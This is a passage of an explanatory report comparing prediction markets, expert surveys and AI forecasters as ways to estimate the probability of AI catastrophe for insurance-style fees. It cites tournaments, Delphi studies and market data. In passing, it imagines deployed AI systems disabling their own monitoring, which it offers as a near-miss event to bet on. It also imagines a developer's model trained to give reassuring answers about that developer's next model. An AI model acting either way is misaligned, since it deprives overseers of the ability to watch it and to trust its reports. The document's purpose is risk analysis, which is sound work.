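The tickets make disaster forecasts worth money to people who might die, and the resort comparison removes much of the effect of interest rates. They don't solve the problem of thin trading, and Hanson accepts that somebody would have to subsidize the scheme. Guards might also refuse to honor the tickets. Hanson replies that a substantial chance of entry is enough, and that policy comparisons are distorted only if the policy itself changes that chance. For AI, the biggest problem is that the tickets cover only disasters that a refuge would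 help people survive. A sealed mine could protect people from an engineered virus, but perhaps not from a hostile AI system that controlled the surface when they came out. Traders would pay nothing extra for a refuge that wouldn't save them, so the price would not reflect the risk of the most complete catastrophes.

### Bets on near misses

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, thinks refuge tickets leave a larger problem unsolved. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that markets correct people who overestimate the risk of extinction, because they keep losing money, but do almost nothing to correct people who underestimate it until the disaster comes. If the true risk is 3% a year and an overconfident trader sells Yes at 1 cent every year, the trader has a 74% chance of ten profitable years in a row and may look like an expert by the end.

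Armstrong would rather have markets on near misses, such as accidents in biology laboratories or conventional wars involving nuclear powers. These happen often enough that traders would lose money by either overestimating or underestimating the risk. For AI, a contract might pay based on how many times a deployed system disables its own monitoring next year, or how many AI failures cost more than $10 million.

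Such contracts can settle within a year, while traders are still alive to collect, and small events bring little risk premium. But they don't measure the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. If traders expect 20 near misses next year and one in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 2%. If the figure is one in 100,000, the risk is 0.02%. For a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $20 billion in the first case and $200 million in the second, and the market would not show which is right. Like Weil's punitive damages, the approach also fails if no near miss comes before the catastrophe. Near-miss markets are still worth having, since they would show which forecasters understand AI failures and would provide one of the two numbers the agency needs.

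### Loans that fall due if the world survives

Someone who expects a catastrophe can bet on it by taking money now and agreeing to repay more if the catastrophe doesn't happen. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

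Such a loan removes the payout problem, because the pessimist can spend the money now and the optimist expects to be alive to collect. But it ties up the lender's money for years, and its terms are hard to turn into a probability. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% a year above inflation, the deal makes financial sense only if the chance of doom is more than about 35%. If he could borrow at 5% above inflation, the chance need only exceed about 6%.

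The lender also risks default, since a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment. Banks normally take collateral against this risk, but locking up the borrower's money would defeat the purpose of the loan. A house would work better because the borrower can keep living in it.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. If many people expected extinction within a few decades, they would save less, and long-term interest rates would rise. But people who expected AI to make them rich would also save less, so high rates alone wouldn't show which outcome people expected.

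### Conditional markets

An agency may care less about the total risk than about whether a safety law would reduce it. A market could address this with two contracts that pay if a disaster happens, one valid only if Congress passes the law and the other only if it doesn't. Traders get their money back on the invalid contract.

The two prices can mislead even if every trader is well informed. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that works but is politically possible only when death rates are high. A market could then correctly predict more deaths with the measure than without it.

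The same could happen with AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and the law would halve the risk in both cases. Congress is more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of disaster with the law | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster without it | 20% | 2% |

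The accurate price is 8.2 cents for the contract with the law and 5.6 cents for the one without it. A reader who took the difference as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law makes disaster more likely. Deciding at random some of the time whether to pass the law would fix this, but a legislature won't do that.

Conditional contracts also have all the same problems with payouts, and they reduce trading because people have to tie up money in bets that may be voided. Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use money, has tried conditional questions, but Asterisk found that the people who might have used the answers have not done so.

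### Markets that settle on later forecasts

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that pays people without using the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. When it closes, the final few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for having moved the forecast closer to the final one.

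Suppose someone raises the forecast from 2% to 5%, and the market closes at 6%. The score is:

0.06 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.98) = 0.026

At $100,000 per point, that person earns about $2,600. If the market had closed at 2%, they would have lost about $1,200. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports, so their forecast should contain the most information and can be used in place of the actual outcome. The flat fee is there because someone near the end could otherwise gain by misleading the few forecasters still to come.

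The market can close the same afternoon it opens, which removes the payout problem, the tied-up money, the risk premium and the argument over what happened. Copying the previous forecast earns nothing, so people have some reason to contribute evidence, which they might not have under the Bayesian Truth Serum.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, but only if everyone reasons perfectly, starts with the same beliefs and has evidence that is independent once the truth is known. AI experts start with very different beliefs and often rely on the same few papers. If 20 people in a row read the same mistaken study, the last forecast will repeat the study's mistake, and the market will pay the forecasters for agreeing.

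Lehmann calls a market that settles on its own final price "a bubble without a fundamental value". Traders in such a market can profit by guessing where the price will end, whether or not that price is near the truth. In a 2019 study, researchers settled a market on scientific replications at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. Lehmann points out that this is not evidence for the method, because participants had traded believing that real results would settle their bets.

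*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) describes a newer market design meant to bring out the reasons behind forecasts. Each expert gets the same amount of play money, and the market includes a chat. At the end, a random draw settles the contract, with the chance of Yes equal to the final price. Experts who have bought Yes gain if the price rises, so they have a reason to post evidence that would persuade others. The organizer can then pay the experts real money in proportion to their winnings.

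They show why the chat matters with an example in which three explanations start out equally likely and only one is true. One expert has ruled out the second explanation and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a 50% probability. If they see only each other's numbers and wrongly assume that they have the same evidence, they stay at 50%. Sharing what they know would let them rule out both alternatives and reach 100%.

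This could help with technical questions about AI, where an expert can post a proof or a test result that others can check. It is less reassuring for a catastrophe in 2050, because a vivid but mistaken story in the chat could raise the price just as well as good evidence, and the storyteller would not lose money if the story later proved wrong.

### Where a market works well

Prediction markets are best suited to short-term contracts on harm that people will survive and that a trusted source will measure. One example is a contract on whether a faulty software update will cause at least $20 billion of losses next year, according to a named insurance data firm. Cloud customers and insurers could buy Yes to protect themselves, which would give informed traders someone to trade with. The exchange should pay interest on traders' money, because at a true probability of 2%, a $1 No contract costs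 about 98 cents and returns only about 2% over the year if it wins, less than a safe bond.

The randomly assigned safety tests described earlier are another good subject for a market. Traders could bet on how each model would do and get their money back on the models the agency doesn't test. Choosing the models at random avoids the error in the safety law example. Developers' employees would know the most, so the agency would have to decide whether to let them trade.

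Prediction markets are poorly suited to a $16 trillion catastrophe with a 0.01% chance, even if everyone survives to collect. A contract paying $1 if it happens would have a fair price of a hundredth of a cent, while exchanges usually quote prices in steps of a cent or a tenth of a cent. In the fee example at the start, a market could therefore supply the probability behind the $0.4 billion charge for the outage, but the probability behind the $1.6 billion charge for the larger disaster would still have to come from experts.

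## Which have been more accurate, experts or prediction markets?

Neither has been consistently better. For world events whose outcomes are known within a year, a well-run survey is about as accurate as a market. Who takes part matters more than which method they use. Specialists have done about as well overall as generalists with good forecasting records. But this evidence comes from elections, wars, prices and test scores. Nobody has a record of forecasting disasters as large as the worst ones in Trout's program.

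A biologist's opinion differs from a market price in three ways: the biologist is a specialist, states a probability instead of trading on it, and is one person instead of hundreds. Comparing the two can't separate the effects of these differences, so the most useful studies change only one at a time.

### Markets against surveys

The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and asked them to forecast events such as elections, ceasefires and missile tests.

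*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) covers two seasons of the tournament, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned people either to trade in a market or to give probabilities in a survey, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the survey answers. But the team surveys beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and corrected the average for being too cautious. The surveys' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the study, told Penn Today that in theory markets should always win (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

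The two groups might still have known different things, so in another experiment the Good Judgment Project asked 535 traders to state a probability each time they placed an order. The same people, with the same information, thus produced both a market price and a survey answer for 113 yes-or-no questions. The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better. The scores here add the squared errors for Yes and No, so they range from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

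| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Also giving more weight to people with good records | 0.217 |
| Also moving the result closer to 0% or 100% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

With all the adjustments, the survey had a slightly lower score than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was about the same as the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% and giving it 66.3%. Publishing only the first and last rows could make markets look much better than surveys.

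Averaging the market price with the adjusted survey was significantly more accurate than using the price alone, and did better on 85% of the questions. The traders therefore knew something useful that their trades did not fully reveal. The survey was more accurate when the outcome was months away or few people were trading, while the price was more accurate just before the outcome. An agency that already had a market would gain from also asking the traders for their opinions.

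These volunteers received a $250 gift card for taking part and competed for a place on a leaderboard. Unlike the developers in Trout's survey, they had no reason to lie.

Markets have only a small advantage in some other fields. *Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, compared them with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sports and film events. Betting markets on American football were only slightly more accurate than polls of fans, and models with two or three variables were nearly as accurate as both. But football fans often see the betting odds, so their poll answers may partly reflect those odds.

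### Choosing the forecasters

The choice of forecasters made more difference to accuracy than the choice between a market and a survey. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary forecasters with people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season, using their scores on 136 questions in the tournament's last season.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Top forecasters |
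|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team survey | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The top forecasters scored about 21% better than the ordinary ones, although there were fewer than a third as many of them. The difference between markets and surveys was again too small to be statistically significant. A simple average of the top forecasters' answers scored 15% better than the ordinary forecasters' answers with the full set of adjustments applied.

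Many of the top forecasters had chosen whether to join the market or the survey, so comparing those two groups is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned ones. But the advantage of a good track record appears in both rows. Top forecasters selected for their trading did as well in later surveys as those selected for their survey answers, so an agency could use either method to find good forecasters.

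Market design also affects accuracy. In a randomized test with more than 1,300 people and 147 questions, a market with Hanson's automated trader was more accurate than one where people could trade only with each other. The advantage was largest when few people were trading.

Trout's plan focuses on paying experts to be honest. These results suggest that an agency should put at least as much effort into choosing the experts, by first testing them on questions it can score within a few months.

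### How pooling changes a small probability

One of the adjustments that helped surveys in the tournament would be risky for rare disasters. When several people each know part of the story, their average tends to be too close to 50%. Suppose ten people each have a different piece of evidence that an election favors one candidate, and each says 70%. Someone with all ten pieces would be more confident than that. Researchers correct for this by extremizing, which moves the average p away from 50%:

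Adjusted probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, the average stays the same. If a is 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%. The researchers chose the values of a that would have worked best in earlier seasons. These were 1.32 for teams of top forecasters, 1.5 for ordinary teams and 2 for the traders who also stated probabilities.

The same three values have a much larger effect on an average of 1%. The last column shows the fee for a $1 trillion disaster.

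| Value of a | Adjusted probability | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 1% | $10 billion |
| 1.32 | 0.23% | $2.3 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.10% | $1.0 billion |
| 2 | 0.01% | $0.1 billion |

All of these values improved forecasts of ordinary events, but choosing among them would change this fee by a factor of more than 20. Nobody can test which one works for AI catastrophes. An agency should probably not extremize these forecasts, and should publish the individual answers so that others can see how much the result depends on the method.

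### Distant and unlikely events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Markets are less well calibrated when the outcome is far off. In the experiment with 535 traders, events priced at 41 to 50 cents during the first half of a question's life happened only about 25% of the time. The survey answers were also too high at that stage, and both the prices and the survey answers improved later. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, a much shorter period than a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 covers.

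In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen reported a similar pattern in a large set of prediction market trades. Prices were reasonably accurate shortly before the outcome, but earlier prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, as one would expect if traders don't want to tie up their money for a small return.

Horse racing provides far more data on unlikely outcomes. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers studied US races from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for bets placed at random. At that rate of loss, a horse at 100 to 1 wins about 0.4% of the time, while the odds imply nearly 1%. The track's commission explains only part of the gap.

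If disaster contracts had the same bias, a fee based on their market price would be too high. Researchers could measure the bias in racing because there were tens of thousands of races a year, but an agency couldn't do the same for a catastrophe.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts' judgements when there is no time to build a long track record. Engineers and scientists have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets.

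Each expert first answers test questions from their own field. The organizer knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each quantity, such as the temperature at which a component fails, an expert gives a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

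The weight has two parts:

Weight = calibration score × information score

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't get a large weight by giving ranges so wide that they almost always contain the true value. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

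Suppose two experts each give a low, middle and high value for ten test questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the low value, four fall between the low and middle values, and five fall between the middle and high values. For the second, two fall below the low value, three between the low and middle values, three between the middle and high values, and two above the high value. Their calibration scores are about 0.68 and 0.10. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets almost seven times as much weight as the second.

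Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015. They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and information. But the gain came from narrower ranges, since the simple average was better calibrated on the held-back questions. For an agency worried about underestimating disasters, wide, well-calibrated ranges may be more useful than narrow ones.

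For AI, the test questions could include the safety test forecasts described earlier and forecasts of how many incidents companies will report next quarter. The weights would help with the outage in the worked fee example, because it resembles past failures. But experts who answer such questions well may be no better at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

### Specialists against generalists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also asked short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 covered AI tests, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The organizers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

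Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

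Knowing the subject made more difference on AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

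Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists were less wrong on all four questions. If the four results were independent, they would favor the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but the same rapid improvement in language models affected them all, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

The specialists were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate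 technology. The two groups' equal overall scores therefore don't show that they are equally accurate on questions about AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about figures that change slowly. Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

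Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk, for every risk the institute examined. Giving more weight to the most accurate participants would therefore not have clearly raised or lowered the group's estimate of extinction risk. In reciprocal scoring, by contrast, AI experts who were good at predicting other people's answers gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. Predicting opinions may take different skills from predicting events.

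Experts' forecasts about AI also change a lot from one survey to the next. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, so at least one of those medians must be inaccurate. Different wording of the same question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

A newer project should provide better evidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and the public. The panel's forecasts in one round, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, included company valuations and hiring. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports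 on the eighth round, the first to revisit a topic from the opening survey of summer 2025. The eighth round also asked about near-term results on a benchmark that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. The outcomes of questions like that one will show whether specialists still have an advantage in forecasting AI.

### Intelligence analysts

US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for their staff. Two researchers, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, found that its prices were more accurate than the forecasts professional analysts made in official intelligence reports. The reports mostly used words instead of numbers, so other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind.

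A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), gives several reasons for doubt. Analysts who enjoy forecasting and are better at it may be more likely to join a market. Traders can state exact numbers, which report writers usually can't. Report writers also answer to their superiors, which may explain why they have been especially cautious on the most important subjects. And a report may have been more accurate than readers' interpretation of it.

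Atanasov and colleagues report that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. That access evidently did not make up for the forecasters' skill and teamwork on those questions. An AI developer's private test results could matter more than the classified information did.

An agency should at least make its experts state numbers. If a report calls a disaster "unlikely", one reader might take that to mean 20% and another 1%. For a $1 trillion loss, those two readings would lead to fees of $200 billion and $10 billion.

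### The nuclear insurers' estimate

Nuclear power is a rare case where two groups estimated the chance of a serious accident before much evidence was available. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout writes that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so 100 reactors would have such an incident every four years on average. The latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout concludes that only the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude.

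The two figures may describe different events, which weakens the comparison. Trout's article doesn't define a serious incident or name the government report. The official number matches the chance of a core meltdown in the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. An insurer might also count an accident that destroyed expensive equipment but melted no fuel. Such accidents are more common than meltdowns, so both estimates could have been right.

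If both rates did refer to large meltdowns, the insurers seem to have been much closer. US power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The chance of at least one meltdown by then was about 71% at the insurers' rate and about 2.5% at the official rate.

But US reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years without another large meltdown. The insurers' rate implies about 12 meltdowns by now, and the official rate implies 0.25. The single meltdown that happened is closer to the official figure. Reactors also became safer after 1979, so an estimate that was right when it was made could be wrong 20 years later. They became safer partly because of that accident, and Trout credits insurers with some of the improvement.

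The case does support the narrower point that people who would have to pay for an accident were willing to give a much higher probability than the official one, and that ignoring them would have been a mistake. But it is only one case, and Trout chose it to argue that insurers can price catastrophes. A fair test would include all the rare disasters for which both insurers and governments made estimates. Insurers would do badly on at least one, since they charged nothing for terrorism cover before 2001.

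### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems improved quickly as forecasters during 2026. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. By July 2026, several AI systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

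Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows a similar trend in a separate contest. In the spring of 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier, they had led by 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means giving the right answer about 22% more probability, such as 61% instead of 50%. A 1.25-point lead is like giving it 50.6% instead of 50%. Ranked individually, though, the professionals still took nine of the top ten places.

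Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of equality. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and that superforecasters usually work in teams and update their answers. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

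A more serious problem is that many of these AI systems had seen a market price. For half its questions, ForecastBench takes an existing market or forecasting site and shows everyone its probability from ten days before the deadline. A forecaster could get a respectable score by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, tested 527 entries and found 442 did significantly worse than the price provided. After allowing for the number of tests, none clearly did better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

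The institute also ran its own simple AI forecasters with and without the market price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, little better than the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. With it, they typically scored 68.1, but copying the price would have scored 70.9, so on average the models did not improve on the market.

The Financial Times found something similar for US interest rates. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system matched the market's accuracy on Federal Reserve decisions, but its explanations showed it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices continued to imply a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgement.

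Information matters as much as the choice of model. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models about 3,000 past Polymarket questions without letting them search the web. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the average rate at which events happened would have scored 0.216. The models were older than the best available by then, and a system with web search would probably do better.

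Even with recent news, AI models can fall behind markets as an event's outcome approaches. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,367 events and found that they took in new information more slowly than markets during this period. Tests on past events can also make AI systems look more accurate than they are, because the answer can leak into the material a model reads. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that several claims of superhuman forecasting rely on such tests.

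### What cheap forecasts would change

Good AI forecasters would make many of the ideas in earlier sections practical, because they could answer far more questions than human experts would have the patience for. An agency could ask for a new probability every day instead of once a year. It could also price a thousand variations of a cloud outage, with and without each precaution, and check whether the answers are consistent.

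Cheaper research would also reduce the subsidy a prediction market needs. In the earlier example, a sponsor had to risk up to $35 million to make a $100,000 study worthwhile for a trader. If an AI system could do the same study for $1,000, the sponsor would have to risk only $350,000.

Asking more AI systems would not always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors on events that happened after their training. If the errors of 100 forecasters were that correlated, averaging their forecasts would be only about as good as averaging those of 1.6 independent forecasters. Metaculus found that combining AI systems stopped helping at around ten systems, and that larger groups did worse.

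Common instructions to AI forecasters could make this problem worse for disasters. Metaculus prompts its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, and following it would have beaten many of the participants in the 2022 tournament. But forecasters who follow it will give a low probability to every unprecedented event, even when there is good evidence that the event is coming.

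The AI developers also have a conflict of interest. If an agency used a company's model to estimate the danger of that company's next model, the company could benefit from training the first model to give reassuring answers. Even without that intention, a model might learn its developer's views on safety. An agency could use models from several companies and exclude each company's model when setting that company's fee, as Trout suggests for human answers. The estimates could still be biased if all the models reflected the industry's opinions.

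A track record also lets people correct human forecasts for bias. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor US democracy, publishes expert forecasts next to those of AI systems. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes a second set of expert figures, adjusted for the experts' tendency to be too pessimistic. Nobody can calculate a similar correction for AI catastrophe, because nobody knows whether experts on it are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

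### No record on unprecedented catastrophes

None of these methods has a track record of predicting the kind of event that dominates Trout's fee. Karger and colleagues argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because forecasters learn slowly whether they were right and good short-range substitutes for long-range questions are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues say that too few forecasts about advanced AI have been settled to check the forecasters' calibration.

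A much larger tournament would help only slowly. Suppose an agency wants to know whether disasters that experts give a 0.1% chance per year happen that often, or ten times as often. With 1,000 separate forecasts, it should expect about one disaster in the first case and ten in the second, which would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. If it asked about 30 unrelated kinds of disaster each year, collecting 1,000 forecasts would take about 33 years, and by then the experts, the AI systems and the dangers would all have changed.

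Nobody can judge a forecaster on a single catastrophe. If one person gives it a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen, the first person's Brier score is worse by only 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet fees based on the expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster would differ by $9.9 billion between the two forecasts.

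## What do current estimates of AI catastrophe say, and why do they differ?

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from less than 0.1% to 70%, largely because they describe different events. One survey covers an accident that kills 50 people by 2050, and another covers the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. Respondents also disagree when asked the same question. In 2022, AI experts gave a probability of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did, and in a later project, weeks of discussion barely changed either side's estimates. A fee for the worst disasters would therefore depend heavily on whom the agency asks and how it combines their answers.

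### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study is a survey with several rounds, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2026 Delphi study whose harm scale appeared earlier, had three rounds between September and November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Trout is one of the study's listed authors, many of whom also served on the panel.

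For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. If organizations and governments continued as they were, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts also considered a future with practical, cost-effective precautions.

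| Risk | Current practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The first figure, 21.5%, is the experts' probability of a disaster that causes either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it includes disasters in which nobody dies. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of these risks already cause more damage than that every year. At a probability of 21.5%, the expected loss is $21.5 billion if the disaster only just passes the financial threshold, and $2.15 trillion if it kills a million people, at $10 million per life. An agency couldn't set a fee without knowing which of these outcomes the experts had in mind.

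The risks are also hard to add up because they overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but it would be far lower if the same few events accounted for most of the risks. The researchers didn't ask for a combined probability.

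The panel may also be more worried than other specialists, because concerned experts may have been more willing to take part. The researchers could track the response to 826 invitations, and 163 of those people completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the precautions scenario short, so each expert could have imagined a different set of policies, and the fall from 21.5% to 12% can't be attributed to any particular policy.

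### The 2022 tournament and the 2026 survey

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a much higher threshold. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The figures covering all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For those figures, the expert column includes specialists in every field, not just AI.

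| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, and the AI experts' was 0.35%. These figures are far below those in the Delphi study, but the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 times as many deaths.

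The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since asked experts about the same kind of catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June 2026. The experts gave separate probabilities of such a catastrophe under slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

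| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the newer panel's 10% estimate for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, though the two panels had different members. An agency using the newer figures would also have to estimate how likely rapid progress is.

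The 2026 survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put this at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. So although the superforecasters gave low figures for extinction, they expect serious accidents from AI and rated them more likely than the experts did.

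Forecasts of the smaller disaster can also be used to check how much of the gap comes from the threshold. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability by 2031 of 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a single category of risk by 2030, even though its death threshold was 20,000 times higher.

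Something else must therefore explain part of the difference. The Delphi experts could count damage to democracy or privacy, and perhaps losses that build up without any single event. The study also reports means, which a few high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians.

### What markets and online forecasters say

Most public forecasts about AI and extinction are on Manifold, where people trade with play money, and Metaculus, where they state probabilities. James Dillard and James Bills each opened a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity, with different deadlines. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) used the tournament's threshold, and jzima (2017) asked about extinction from any cause.

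| Question by | Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillard | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | June 2026 | 14% | 814 traders, 4.2 million in play money |
| Bills | AI wipes out humanity before 2060 | June 2026 | 12% | 209 traders, 283,000 in play money |
| lbiii | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 | October 2025 | 2% | 76 forecasters |
| jzima | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | November 2025 | 1% | Not shown |

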